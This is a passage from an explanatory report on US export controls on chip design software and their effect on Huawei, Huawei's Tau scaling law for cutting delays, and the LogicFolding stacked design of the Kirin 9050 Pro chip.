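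The 2020 rules also limit Tau EDA's legal benefit to Huawei. A chip designed entirely with Chinese programs no longer depends on American software, but a foundry that uses American machines still needs a licence to make the chip for Huawei. The Chinese foundries Huawei now depends on also own American machines, so the new software removes only one of Washington's two grounds for objecting.

### Huawei's claim of 14-nanometre tools

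Huawei first publicly described the replacement effort in late February 2023, when Xu Zhijun, one of its rotating chairmen, spoke at a company event. According to a transcript quoted in Caixin's *Huawei Develops Chip Design Tool to Counter U.S. Curbs on Tech Exports* (2023), Xu said that Huawei and several Chinese software companies had developed design tools for chips at 14 nanometres and above, where "above" means older processes with larger features. Huawei confirmed the remarks to China Daily, whose article appeared in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper. Xu also said that Huawei would finish a comprehensive verification of the tools that year.

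Xu's other figure, 78 replaced tools, covers more than chip design software. China Daily describes them as software tools hit by the American ban, while TechNode, which relied on Caixin's Chinese report, describes them as software and hardware development tools that originally came from American and European manufacturers. Huawei also develops phones, network equipment and software, which require their own tools. The figure therefore doesn't show how many chip design programs Huawei replaced or how many stages of chip design the Chinese tools could handle.

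Fourteen nanometres was a modest target for Huawei, which had been selling 7-nanometre chips for more than four years. Experts told China Daily that 14-nanometre design tools were mid-range but still a breakthrough. The target was harder than 28 nanometres because most foundries switched to a new type of transistor at around 14 to 16 nanometres. In older processes, the channel that carries the transistor's current lies flat in the silicon. In the newer ones, it stands up as a thin fin, and the gate that switches the current wraps around three sides of it. Design tools for these newer processes have to calculate the resistance and capacitance of a more complicated shape.

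If Huawei had tested a complete chain of Chinese tools on a 14-nanometre chip in 2023, He Qing's claim that Tau EDA was the first such integration would be wrong. Perhaps the verification covered each tool separately or took longer than Xu had promised, or perhaps He Qing exaggerated. Richardson and Aarne's description of the Chinese market fits the first two explanations better. Writing after Huawei's 7-nanometre chip of 2023, they said Empyrean's full set of tools supported 28-nanometre designs. But Empyrean's catalogue is only weak evidence of what Huawei had in-house.

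Customers also had to be willing to use the new tools. An engineer who chooses an unproven program saves a licence fee but risks a faulty chip, which costs much more. According to China Daily, a group of Chinese insurers had created insurance policies to promote domestic chip products, including design tools. Insurance can compensate a company for a failed chip, but not for reaching the market half a year late. Huawei had a stronger motive than other customers to use the new tools because it could not legally buy the established ones.

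### How did Huawei design a 7-nanometre chip?

In August 2023, half a year after Xu's speech, Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China. The tools Xu had described did not support 7-nanometre design. Richardson and Aarne assume that Huawei designed the chip with American software, and they consider three ways it could have obtained that software.

Richardson and Aarne think piracy is the least likely possibility. It is technically possible, since the Chinese chip company InnoGrit hacked licence keys from Synopsys. But a foundry normally supports only the latest version of its process design kit (PDK), and Richardson and Aarne report that PDK updates check the customer's software licence, so a customer without a valid one would stand out. This argument is stronger for TSMC than for Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, which is itself on the Entity List and has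 little reason to enforce American licences against its most important customer. Richardson and Aarne also argue that a software supplier could sue Huawei abroad, where it sells products.

The second possibility is that Huawei used software licences it had bought legally. These licences usually last for a fixed period. Richardson and Aarne found one source that put Huawei's contracts at one year and another that put typical contracts at three. They also report a rumour that Huawei signed a contract for several years just before the 2022 controls. By then, however, Huawei had been on the Entity List for three years, so any new contract would have required an export licence. Huawei could only have bought the software legally without one before 16 May 2019. A three-year contract from that month would have run out in May 2022, about 15 months before the phone went on sale. Manufacturing and testing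 a chip takes many months, so Huawei could have finished most of the design by then. Old licences could therefore explain the 2023 chip, but they are a less convincing explanation for later chips.

Richardson and Aarne think the third route, using shell companies and other intermediaries, is the most likely. Someone can set up a company within days, but officials may need years to shut it down. The databases BIS uses to look for suspicious buyers crash routinely, according to a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Journalists also documented Huawei's failed attempt to share software licences through a joint project with the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics.

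A later case shows that a banned customer can obtain such tools for years. In July 2025 the US Justice Department announced that Cadence would plead guilty to supplying a Chinese military university on the Entity List and pay more than $140 million in penalties. The sales lasted from 2015 to 2021, and some went through an alias of the university. The case did not involve Huawei, so it is not evidence that Huawei obtained tools this way.

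Selling the software only as an online service would make evasion harder, because the supplier could see who was using it and from where, and could cut off a suspicious customer at once. Richardson and Aarne do not expect this to solve the problem, because buyers can use forged identity documents and hide their location. They expect it to work best for software for designing gate-all-around chips. When they wrote, only Samsung was manufacturing these chips, so suppliers had few customers to check. TSMC and Intel have since started production, and the list of legitimate customers has grown.

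### A control on one type of transistor

In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the channel on all four sides instead of three, which lets it shut off the current more completely. BIS considered this type essential for processes at 3 nanometres and below, and it expected military uses such as faster and more radiation-resistant chips. In August 2022 it therefore restricted the software for designing them, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). The control took effect on 14 October 2022. It applies to a program that meets two conditions:

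- Its maker specially designed it for developing circuits with any gate-all-around structure.
- It turns code into a finished layout, or it optimises power or timing.

The words "specially designed" are hard to apply because the same placement program can work with fin transistors or gate-all-around transistors, depending on which PDK the user loads. BIS conceded that it can be difficult to tell whether a program meets the condition, and asked the industry which features were specific to gate-all-around transistors. According to Richardson and Aarne, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens all complained about contradictions in the rule. The suppliers could respond by removing the gate-all-around features and selling otherwise similar programs to Chinese customers.

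The rule targeted software for designing one generation of transistors, so the near-identical tools that critics call a loophole were outside its intended scope. Those tools could also design more advanced chips than Richardson and Aarne suggest. They write that only gate-all-around software can design 3-nanometre chips, but TSMC's 3-nanometre process still uses fins. The distinction made no legal difference to Huawei, because the Entity List already barred it from both versions. It did matter to other Chinese companies, some of which might have passed a program on to Huawei.

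The 2022 control would not affect a company that stacks older transistors. A LogicFolding chip with fin transistors in every layer contains no gate-all-around structure. If even one layer used gate-all-around transistors, the software for designing that chip could fall under the control. Regulators assumed that progress would come from better transistors, whereas Huawei plans to get more out of the ones that Chinese foundries can already make.

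The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap in December 2024. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a licence for design software if the supplier knows that the customer will use it for an advanced chip to be made in China. Under American rules, a processor is advanced if it is made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or if its transistors are not flat. Fin transistors are not flat, so the control applies to stacked chips made from them. However, the control depends on what the supplier knows, and a customer can lie about where it plans to manufacture the chip.

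The same rule introduced controls on software for advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one component. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* lists this among the most significant changes. LogicFolding bonds separately made layers, so the controls might cover software for designing it, depending on whether officials regard the layers as several chips in one package or as a single chip.

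BIS also stated that a licence key, the code that unlocks a program or renews the right to use it, falls under the same restrictions as the program, and it specifically mentioned chip design tools. So a supplier can't avoid the rules by sending a new key for software that the customer installed years ago. The law firm Thompson Hine thinks this may also cover some software that customers use online. For Huawei, the statement was more a clarification than a new ban, and it doesn't affect licences without an expiry date.

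### Five weeks without American tools

In May 2025 BIS went much further, sending letters to the three large suppliers that required a licence for ordinary chip design software whenever a party to the sale was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere in the world. According to Kirkland & Ellis's (2025) summary of the letter to Cadence, BIS cited an unacceptable risk of military use. The letters made no exception for older processes, so a company designing a simple chip for a washing machine faced the same requirement as one designing an AI processor.

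Siemens received its letter on 23 May. Synopsys (2025) received one on 29 May and withdrew its financial forecast for the year the same day. Its shares lost more than 10% in two days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025). The reaction is understandable, since China accounted for about 16% of Synopsys's revenue, or roughly $1 billion, in the 2024 financial year. China's share of Cadence's revenue that year was about 12%.

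On 2 July, BIS told Synopsys (2025) that it had withdrawn the restrictions with immediate effect, as part of a trade truce in which China agreed to ease its own limits on rare-earth exports. The next day, *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025) announced that Siemens had restored access and resumed sales and support for Chinese customers, subject to other export control laws. Neither the letters nor their withdrawal changed anything for Huawei, because the Entity List was still in force.

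The latest US chip rule took effect on 19 November 2026, five days before Tau EDA was presented. The summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers AI chips, data centres and the checks that foundries must make, but mentions no new control on design software. The rule could still affect the market for that software. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), it leaves foundries fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from certain designers is not a restricted AI chip. This could make it harder for designers headquartered in China to have advanced chips made abroad. If they move production to China instead, the 2024 rule restricts the American software they can use to design those chips.

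### American suppliers in China in 2026

The American suppliers still want to sell in China. On 30 September 2026 Synopsys announced an agreement with OpenAI to build GPT-Synopsys, an AI model meant to automate chip design. Its chief product management officer, Ravi Subramanian, then told Nikkei Asia that Synopsys was exploring partnerships with Chinese AI laboratories to offer similar tools in China, as 凤凰网's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作，在华加速芯片设计* (2026) reported. Synopsys therefore probably does not expect to lose the Chinese market soon. But these plans are at an early stage, and Synopsys could not supply Huawei without a licence.

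Synopsys also forecast that its revenue would grow by 15% in the 2027 financial year, to $11.15 billion. This suggests that the company can grow under the present restrictions, although the forecast covers worldwide revenue, and sales elsewhere could hide a decline in China. Its Chinese business now depends on companies that design older types of chips and companies that have advanced chips made abroad. Chinese suppliers can compete soonest for the customers designing older chips, because older processes place lower demands on the tools.

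### Did the controls slow Huawei or help its suppliers?

Supporters of the controls can point to how far Huawei fell back. It sold a 5-nanometre processor in 2020 but a 7-nanometre one in 2023, and the replacement tools Xu described that year worked only down to 14 nanometres. Xu said Huawei still faced formidable challenges. Richardson and Aarne report that Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, considered the restrictions on Huawei and the Chinese network equipment maker ZTE so successful that they inspired the controls of 2022. A veteran of the Chinese chip industry told the news service Cailian that gate-all-around software was the most worrying loss among the four technologies BIS restricted in August 2022.

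Richardson and Aarne object that these assessments blame the software ban for damage done by other restrictions. Every control on design software they examined came with hardware controls, and Huawei lost its foundry as well as its software suppliers. The order of events supports their objection. Huawei launched a 5-nanometre chip well after the Entity List cut off its software updates, and it fell back to 7 nanometres only after TSMC stopped deliveries. The letters of May 2025 came closer to testing software restrictions alone, but five weeks is too short to measure an effect on projects that take years.

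Others argue that the controls created the market for Chinese tools. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Chinese telecoms industry association, told China Daily that the controls were motivating Chinese companies to invest more. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) reports on a study that reached a similar conclusion about technology supply chains in general. China Daily also cited the growth of Chinese chip design companies, whose combined revenue rose 16.5% to 534.57 billion yuan in 2022. That figure measures chip sales, and many of these companies could still design their chips with American software, so it is poor evidence for either side.

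New design tools need customers and foundry support to improve, and the Entity List made Huawei a very large customer for Chinese tools. Huawei could not wait for these tools to match American ones, so it had to help improve them. Phlexing would have struggled to win such a partner in open competition with Synopsys.

China might have developed the tools anyway. BIS wrote in the 2024 rule that Chinese leaders had pursued an independent chip industry for decades. Comparing Huawei with Chinese companies that could still buy American software can help separate the effect of government policy from that of the export controls. If policy were the main cause, both should have switched at a similar pace. Huawei was cut off first and also connected the toolchain, while Synopsys still sees a business worth expanding among the other companies. This suggests that the ban sped up the change, at least at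 Huawei. But Huawei is also richer and more technically capable than most Chinese chip designers, so the comparison can't prove it.

Washington has little room to tighten the controls on Huawei directly, because Huawei already needs a licence for everything, but it could still tighten them in other ways. It could spend more on finding Huawei's intermediaries, which would not push any legitimate customer towards Chinese software. It could also restrict more of the technology for stacked chips. The consultancy Sinolytics, in *Semiconductors*, expects more scrutiny of packaging equipment, materials and design tools if Huawei's approach proves credible. Or Washington could bring back the May 2025 ban for all of China. Huawei's intermediaries would then have fewer places to buy, but every other Chinese chip designer would become a potential customer for Phlexing and its competitors.

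A new ban of that kind would also do less harm the longer Washington waits. In 2025 Chinese companies temporarily lost their suppliers and learned that this could happen overnight. They can now keep using American tools while they test Chinese ones on less important projects, which Huawei could not do in 2019.

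## What does the Tau scaling law say, and is it a law?

After 2020 Huawei could no longer count on a new manufacturing process to make its chips faster. At an engineering conference in Shanghai on 25 May 2026, He Tingbo, the president of its semiconductor business, proposed the Tau scaling law as another way to plan progress. Huawei (2026) presented it as a new guiding principle for the whole industry, under which chipmakers would aim to reduce delays instead of dimensions.

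He Tingbo posted the full argument the same day on ChinaXiv, a Chinese server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Ma (2026) reports in *Huawei-proposed new theory promises to transform chipmaking* that the paper also appeared in the journal Science China Information Sciences. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, He (2026) argues that shrinking transistors was only a means of saving time. Smaller transistors switched faster, signals in denser wiring had less far to travel, and a chip with more circuits exchanged less data with other chips. She reasons that if users benefited from the time saved, engineers should aim to save time and treat shrinking as one of many ways to do it.

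Shrinking transistors also made them cheaper, which is how phones came to have room for thousands of photos. The argument leaves out this benefit, and seconds are a poor measure of it.

### Moore and Dennard

Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year. He drew a line through a few data points and extended it by ten years. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, a figure He Tingbo's paper dates to 1965. No physical principle forced chips to follow the forecast, but they did, partly because machine makers, foundries and chip designers all planned for the next generation to arrive on schedule. He Tingbo calls this an "industry compact".

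Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM supplied the physics in 1974. They worked out what happens if engineers divide all dimensions of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor k:

| Quantity | Changes by | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance C | 1/k | 29% lower |
| Current I | 1/k | 29% lower |
| Delay, C · V / I | 1/k | 29% shorter |
| Power per transistor, V · I | 1/k² | 49% lower |
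| Area per transistor | 1/k² | 49% smaller |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | unchanged |

Twice as many transistors therefore fit on the same chip, each switches faster, and the chip gets no hotter. This lasted until around 2005. By then, lowering the threshold voltage further would have made transistors leak too much current when switched off, so designers could no longer reduce the supply voltage in step with the transistors' dimensions.

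Unlike transistors, wires don't get faster as they shrink. If a wire shrinks by a factor of k in every direction, its resistance rises by k, because its cross-section shrinks faster than its length. Its capacitance falls by k, so the product of the two, which determines the delay, stays the same. A wire that crosses the whole chip keeps its length, because the chip doesn't get smaller, but its cross-section still shrinks. Its delay rises by k², nearly doubling when k = 1.4. Better metals, better insulators and thicker upper layers have offset some of this delay, but He Tingbo writes that the resistance and capacitance of the wires nearest a transistor now add several times as much delay as the transistor itself.

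### Four layers and one formula

In circuit theory τ is the time constant of a circuit, or roughly how quickly a signal can swing from one state to the other, as CGTN (2026) explains. For a simple circuit it is resistance times capacitance. He Tingbo uses the letter much more broadly, for delays that range from picoseconds in a transistor to seconds in a data centre:

| Layer | What τ stands for | Ways to reduce it |
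|---|---|---|
| Transistor | Switching time | Better materials and shapes, less resistance and capacitance in the nearest wires |
| Circuit | Travel time of a signal along its path | Better conductors and insulators, shorter wires through stacking |
| Chip | Time for computing and for reaching memory | Architecture, more suitable memory on the chip |
| System | Time for messages between chips | Network layout, simpler protocols |

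She combines the layers in one expression:

τ = f(τ_transistor, τ_circuit, τ_chip, τ_system)

Her paper does not specify f, saying only that the delay at each layer consists of the delays below it and the overheads that the layer adds. The choice of f greatly affects how much an improvement shortens the total delay. Suppose a job takes 10 milliseconds, of which the chip computes for 4 and waits for data for 6. If f is a sum, doubling the computing speed cuts the total to 8 milliseconds, but if f is a product, it cuts the total to 5. A sum is more realistic here, though some factors do multiply, such as the length of a clock tick and the number of ticks a program needs.

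The paper's second formula describes progress from one generation, n, to the next:

τ_{n+1} = τ_n / α

The larger α is, the faster the delay falls. He Tingbo gives different values for different uses, which she says come from production experience, and states them per year:

| Use | α per year | Speed-up after 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and other devices with little power | about 1.3 | 2.2 times | 14 times |
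| Safety-critical autonomous systems | about 1.5 | 3.4 times | 58 times |
| AI | up to 10 | up to 1,000 times | up to 10 billion times |

The last value can't describe a steady trend, though a single change can produce a jump of that size. By Huawei's account, the new connection between AI chips cuts the time for reaching remote memory about 500-fold, which would be equal to 2.7 years of progress at α = 10. Huawei can't repeat that every few years, because the remaining delay is about 100 nanoseconds, in which light travels only 30 metres. He Tingbo herself forecasts much slower growth for AI hardware, with its level of integration rising more than 100-fold between 2026 and 2035, or about 1.7-fold a year.

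### Why shorter wires save time

At the circuit layer, the law rests on ordinary physics. Take a wire of length L with resistance r and capacitance c per micrometre. The charge for a short piece of the wire, dx, at a distance x from the start has to pass through all the resistance before it, which is r · x. The piece therefore adds r · x · c · dx to the delay. Adding up all the pieces gives

t = ∫₀ᴸ r · x · c dx = ½ · r · c · L²

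Delay is proportional to the square of the wire's length, so a wire that is 30% shorter has 0.7² = 0.49 times the delay, or about half. The 100-micrometre wire from the extraction example, with 1,250 ohms and 20 femtofarads, has a delay of 12.5 picoseconds. At 70 micrometres, the delay is 6.1 picoseconds.

Real circuits gain less than this because the gate that drives the wire also has resistance, and all the charge has to pass through it. With a plausible 2,000 ohms, the gate adds 40 picoseconds for the 100-micrometre wire and 28 for the shorter one. The total delay falls by 35%, from 52.5 to 34.1 picoseconds.

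Designers also break up long wires with repeaters, the gates that refresh the signal. If they cut the wire into m equal pieces and each repeater takes a time t_r, the delay becomes

t = ½ · r · c · L² / m + m · t_r

More pieces reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, and the delay is then

t = L · √(2 · r · c · t_r)

The delay is now proportional to the wire's length, not its square. A signal would take 1,250 picoseconds, almost four ticks of a 3 GHz clock, to cross a millimetre of the same thin wire in one piece. With the wire split into ten pieces and repeaters that take 12.5 picoseconds each, it would take 250. A 0.7-millimetre wire, split into seven such pieces, would take 175 picoseconds, which is 30% less. It would also need three fewer repeaters, which saves space and power. The formula treats t_r as fixed, although in practice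 it depends on the size of the repeater and the wire behind it.

In the running-total circuit, the wires took 140 of the 325 picoseconds. Cutting their delay by 30% would shorten the path to 283 picoseconds and allow a clock about 15% faster, while halving it would allow one about 27% faster. He Tingbo reports wires about 30% shorter in one processor core of Huawei's first stacked phone chip, and a maximum clock frequency nearly 13% higher for the chip, which is closer to the linear estimate of 15%. The comparison is loose because the circuit's delays are invented, and the wires on the chip's slowest path may have shortened by more or less than average.

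### Does the phone roadmap fit the rule?

He Tingbo's paper includes a table of past and planned clock frequencies for the fastest cores of Huawei's Kirin phone processors. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, lists the matching transistor densities, in millions per square millimetre. From 2026 on, each density is the number of transistors in both layers of the stacked chip divided by the area of a single footprint.

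| Year | Clock (GHz) | Change | Density | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.60 | | 126 | |
| 2024 | 2.65 | 2% | 126 | 0% |
| 2025 | 2.75 | 4% | 155 | 23% |
| 2026 | 3.10 | 13% | 238 | 54% |
| 2027 (planned) | 3.39 | 9% | 252 | 6% |
| 2028 (planned) | 3.71 | 9% | 266 | 6% |
| 2029 (planned) | 4.00 | 8% | 277 | 4% |

Clock speed is supposed to rise by 29% in total from 2026 to 2029, or about 9% a year. With α = 1.3, the delay would have to shrink by a factor of 1.3 every year, and a clock that kept pace would reach 6.8 GHz in 2029. So most of α has to come from elsewhere. If gains at different layers multiply, the other layers have to contribute about 19% a year. Processors can do more work per tick, fetch data from memory sooner or hand tasks to specialised circuits, and better software can finish a job in fewer steps, but the paper does not break α down into these sources.

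Multiplying the growth of the clock by the growth of density gives 31% a year from 2023 to 2026, which is close to α = 1.3. This may be a coincidence, since He Tingbo does not say that she calculated α this way, and density is not a time. The match also depends on the one-time change from one layer to two. The same calculation gives 14% a year before the change, from 2023 to 2025, and 15% a year for the plan from 2026 to 2029. Either Huawei expects phones to fall well short of α = 1.3 after 2026, or α measures something that is in neither column.

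Designers can use some of the saved time to extend battery life. A chip with shorter wires can run at a lower voltage, which slows its gates but lets it do the same work in the same time with less energy. He Tingbo expects the efficiency of Kirin chips to more than double in three to five years, which requires annual gains of at least 26% over three years or 15% over five. But a designer who uses the saved time this way has not reduced τ. He Tingbo concedes that τ is "a time law, not a joule law", and that a computer ten times faster with ten times the power consumption would not break any scaling principle. Dennard's equations covered both speed and power, so a chip that followed them could not overheat merely because it had more transistors.

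### What could prove the law wrong?

It is hard to name a measurement that would show the Tau scaling law had failed. Anyone can check Moore's forecast by counting transistors, and engineers could see from supply voltages that Dennard's rule had failed. But nobody outside Huawei can calculate the total τ, because f is unspecified. And since α depends on the application, Huawei can explain a disappointing year in one product by pointing to a different kind of product.

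Huawei also applies the law very widely. It says it designed and mass-produced 381 chips based on the law in six years, though it made the law public only at the end of that period. The count begins in May 2020, the month of Washington's first foundry restrictions. It apparently includes the phone processors of 2023 to 2025, whose clock speed rose by only 3% a year. In October 2026 the company extended the law to base stations for mobile networks, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei deploys Tau Law in base-station design* (2026). He Tingbo's list of α values has none for base stations.

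The paper does contain some claims that can fail. A Kirin chip that runs below 3.39 GHz in 2027 would miss the roadmap, though Huawei could still say that the phone had become faster at another layer. Another is a condition for stacking:

τ_benefit > τ_penalty

The benefit is the time saved by shorter wires and a larger effective area, and the penalty is the time added by the vertical connections, which also have resistance and capacitance. Engineers can compare the two for any given circuit to decide whether to stack it, but a negative result would only mean that the circuit should stay flat.

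He Tingbo calls for benchmarks that report the delay at every layer of a system instead of a single score, so that companies can see where to invest next. Such benchmarks could also make the whole theory testable. If Huawei fixed f, chose a task and published these delays every year, outsiders could calculate α themselves and check whether a gain at one layer speeds up the whole system by as much as f predicts.

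For now, the word "law" overstates what the Tau scaling law is. *Tau Scaling Law* (2026), from the Chinese state-owned newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls it a newly proposed methodology whose use in different settings is still an open question. Global Semi Research's *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (2026), a largely favourable analysis in an investment newsletter, also calls it a methodology. It could still come to work as Moore's law did, as a schedule that many companies plan around, but those companies would need a number they can all measure.

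### What changed in version 2

The second version of He's *A time scaling theory for multi-layer electronic systems* is dated 3 July 2026. Its English abstract changes the main energy result from "a 41% power-efficiency gain" to a 41% reduction in power consumption at equivalent performance. A chip that does 41% more work per unit of energy needs only 29% less power for the same job. To cut power by 41%, it would have to do 69% more work per unit of energy. The new wording is clearer and makes a stronger claim, so "41%" is ambiguous when quoted without the version.

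Version 2 also adds test data from mass production. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports that, at equal performance and 25 °C, the new chip's cores ran at 0.9 volts, compared with 1.1 volts for the 2025 Kirin. TechSoda also reports that Huawei was already testing silicon for the 2027 chip and that the 2028 and 2029 designs were in their final checks before tapeout.

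TechSoda presents the clock roadmap to 4 GHz as part of the new version, and TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* does the same with the plan to stack circuits in Huawei's AI chips around 2030, but He Tingbo had published both in May. Neither account mentions a formula for f or a derivation of α, the two additions that would have done the most to make the theory testable by outsiders.

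### A new theory or a new name?

Many people in the industry think the Tau scaling law offers little that is new. Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, written for the chip research firm TechInsights, says that Huawei "simply rebranded advanced packaging as LogicFolding". He argues that stacking logic on logic is an old idea that made little headway for five decades because of cost and heat. Zhang (2026), in *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law reframes packaging-led scaling as China's post-sanctions roadmap*, also calls the law a rebranding, but says it gives China's chip industry a clear direction. The chip analyst Ian Cutress, quoted in Wccftech's *Cut Off From EUV By US Sanctions, Huawei Is Redefining Moore's Law*, sees a change of goal and says Huawei is setting Moore's law aside because it can't compete on those terms.

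Part of this criticism is about the stacking technique. In response, Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's semiconductor business, told Baptista and Pan of Reuters that Huawei splits a circuit's slowest paths across layers more finely than is usual in stacked chips. He may be right, but a new way of stacking would not make the law new. Critics of the law itself told Reuters that chip designers have always tried to cut delays.

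He Tingbo anticipated the charge of relabelling and answered that τ is the same quantity at every layer, so people who develop transistors, circuits and whole computers can argue about it in the same units. Under this rule, an improvement counts only if it makes the whole system faster, so a faster transistor would not count if the chip spent most of its time waiting for memory.

Processor designers have worked with a shared measure of this kind for decades. A standard textbook formula, which John Hennessy and David Patterson popularised in 1990, gives the running time of a program as

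time = instructions × ticks per instruction × seconds per tick

Software mostly determines the number of instructions, the processor's architecture determines how many ticks each one needs, and circuits and transistors determine how long a tick lasts. The formula already expresses several teams' work in one unit, and it specifies f, but it covers only a single processor. He Tingbo mainly adds a wider scope, from the wires beside a transistor to a data centre full of chips.

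Her best example of the shared target is an optical link between AI chips. Engineers usually include a signal processor in such links to keep errors rare, but it uses a lot of power. Huawei left it out, accepted more errors and used the communication protocol to handle them. A team responsible only for the optics would be unlikely to propose this, so the example supports her view that engineers should make trade-offs across layers. But she lists its advantages as lower power, lower cost and a simpler design, and doesn't list any time savings. Huawei's engineers therefore seem to have been weighing several targets, as engineers elsewhere do.

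If sharing time as a target changes how teams work, their design tools should change too, since today's tools treat area, speed and power largely as separate goals. Handel Jones, head of the consultancy International Business Strategies, said in a panel discussion that optimising whole systems for time would dramatically change what design software has to do. Tau EDA is named after the law, but GloryEX and GloryBolt work near the bottom of He Tingbo's scale, on a chip's wires and power supply. The accounts of the November forum mention no tool that traces a delay from a wire up to a whole computer.

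Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has made a smaller claim for the law than He Tingbo has. Her paper proposes it as the successor to Moore's law for the entire industry and declares the era of shrinking transistors over. *Huawei's Tau Scaling Law* (Cao, 2026) reported in July that Ren, in internal remarks, called it "the only path forward for Huawei". Ren said that other manufacturers have several paths to choose from and that Huawei did not mean to disrupt or replace anything. DIGITIMES's *Huawei founder endorses Tau Law as sole path for post-Moore chip development* (2026) likewise describes the law as a way to keep chips improving while Huawei lacks access to the best manufacturing technology.

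Ren's version fits the evidence better. According to Caixin's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026), TSMC has mass-produced stacked chips since 2022 and plans to introduce a 1.4-nanometre process in 2028. TSMC's customers can therefore shorten delays with both smaller transistors and stacking, while Huawei has to get most of its α from wires, architecture and networks.

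## How does LogicFolding work, and what has the silicon shown?

Huawei unveiled its first mass-produced LogicFolding chip on 7 September 2026, in a phone with a screen that folds twice, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026). Huawei sells the chip as the Kirin 9050 Pro, and it appears in He Tingbo's papers as Kirin 2026. Like other phone processors, it combines a CPU for general computing, a GPU for graphics, an NPU for AI and a DSP for signal processing. Phones are a hard test for stacking because they have no fan and their processors can use only a few watts.

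### Two wafers, face to face

Hybrid bonding starts with two finished wafers, each with its own transistors and metal layers. The factory polishes the top of each wafer flat, leaving small copper pads in a layer of oxide. Machines turn one wafer over, line up the pads and press the two surfaces together. When the factory heats the pair, the oxide surfaces bond chemically, and the copper pads expand towards each other and fuse. *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026) calls the process closer to welding than to packaging.

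Huawei bonds whole wafers because they can be aligned more accurately than chips cut from one wafer and placed one by one on the other. Accuracy matters a great deal because there are only 1.5 micrometres between pads. He Tingbo gives 0.5 micrometres as the upper limit for misalignment. If each pad were 0.75 micrometres wide, a shift that large would leave only a third of the contact area, while pads 5 micrometres wide would keep 90%.

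The drawback of bonding whole wafers is that the factory can't leave out faulty chips, so a good chip may end up on a bad one. If 80% of the chips on each wafer worked, only 64% of the pairs would, even with perfect bonding. The chips on both wafers also need the same outline. Photographs by the analysis firm Kurnal Insights, described in IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), show two dies (single pieces of silicon) that both measure 11.13 by 10.84 millimetres.

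Since the metal layers of both dies face inwards, power and outside signals have to enter through the back of one die. They cross the silicon through copper columns called through-silicon vias. Geekerwan, a Chinese channel that tests phones and chips, had a laboratory cut the processor open. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that Geekerwan counted about 80,000 of these vias in the lower die. Designers have to keep transistors away from them, which reduces the die's usable area by about 8%.

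Geekerwan's estimate of eight percent is higher than Huawei's own figures suggest. Eight percent of 120.65 square millimetres, divided among 80,000 vias, is about 120 square micrometres per via. He Tingbo's May paper gives a spacing of less than 6 micrometres, which works out to less than 36 square micrometres per via. Huawei may have placed the vias further apart than its process allows, or Geekerwan's estimate may be too high.

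### The gear ratio

The gear ratio is the spacing of the bonding pads divided by the spacing of the wires in the top metal layer. For Kirin 2026 it is

1.5 µm / 0.72 µm ≈ 2.1

A strip 7.2 micrometres wide has room for ten top-layer wires but fewer than five pads. If all ten signals needed to cross to the other die there, most would have to run sideways to a free pad. These detours add resistance and capacitance, which folding is supposed to remove. He Tingbo recommends keeping the ratio of pad spacing to wire spacing below about 3 and considers 1 ideal, because each wire could then have a pad directly above it.

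A square grid with a spacing of 1.5 micrometres has 1/1.5² = 0.444 pads per square micrometre, or about 444,000 per square millimetre. Halving the spacing quadruples the number. The table applies the same calculation to the other spacings in the September paper, assuming that the chip keeps its present size:

| Pad spacing | Gear ratio | Pads per mm² | Pads on 120.65 mm² | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
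| 10 µm | 14 | 10,000 | 1.2 million | Some of the most advanced stacked logic chips on the market |
| 1.5 µm | 2.1 | 444,000 | 54 million | Kirin 2026 |
| 1 µm | 1.4 | 1 million | 121 million | Kirin 2027 |
| 0.72 µm | 1 | 1.9 million | 233 million | Planned within three years |
| 0.48 µm | 0.67 | 4.3 million | 524 million | Later |

The figure of 54 million is close to Huawei's 50 million connections, so the pads probably cover almost the entire chip. The close match also supports the claimed spacing, because Kurnal Insights measured the area independently.

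Only 10% to 15% of the connections, or 5 to 7.5 million, carry signals. He Tingbo doesn't explain the low share, but the manufacturing method suggests several reasons. Copper and oxide wear down at different rates during polishing, so factories prefer an even grid of pads across the whole wafer, including places where no signal needs to cross. Many pads may therefore connect to nothing. Others supply power to the upper die. Huawei also folded only selected paths, which limits how many signals have to cross.

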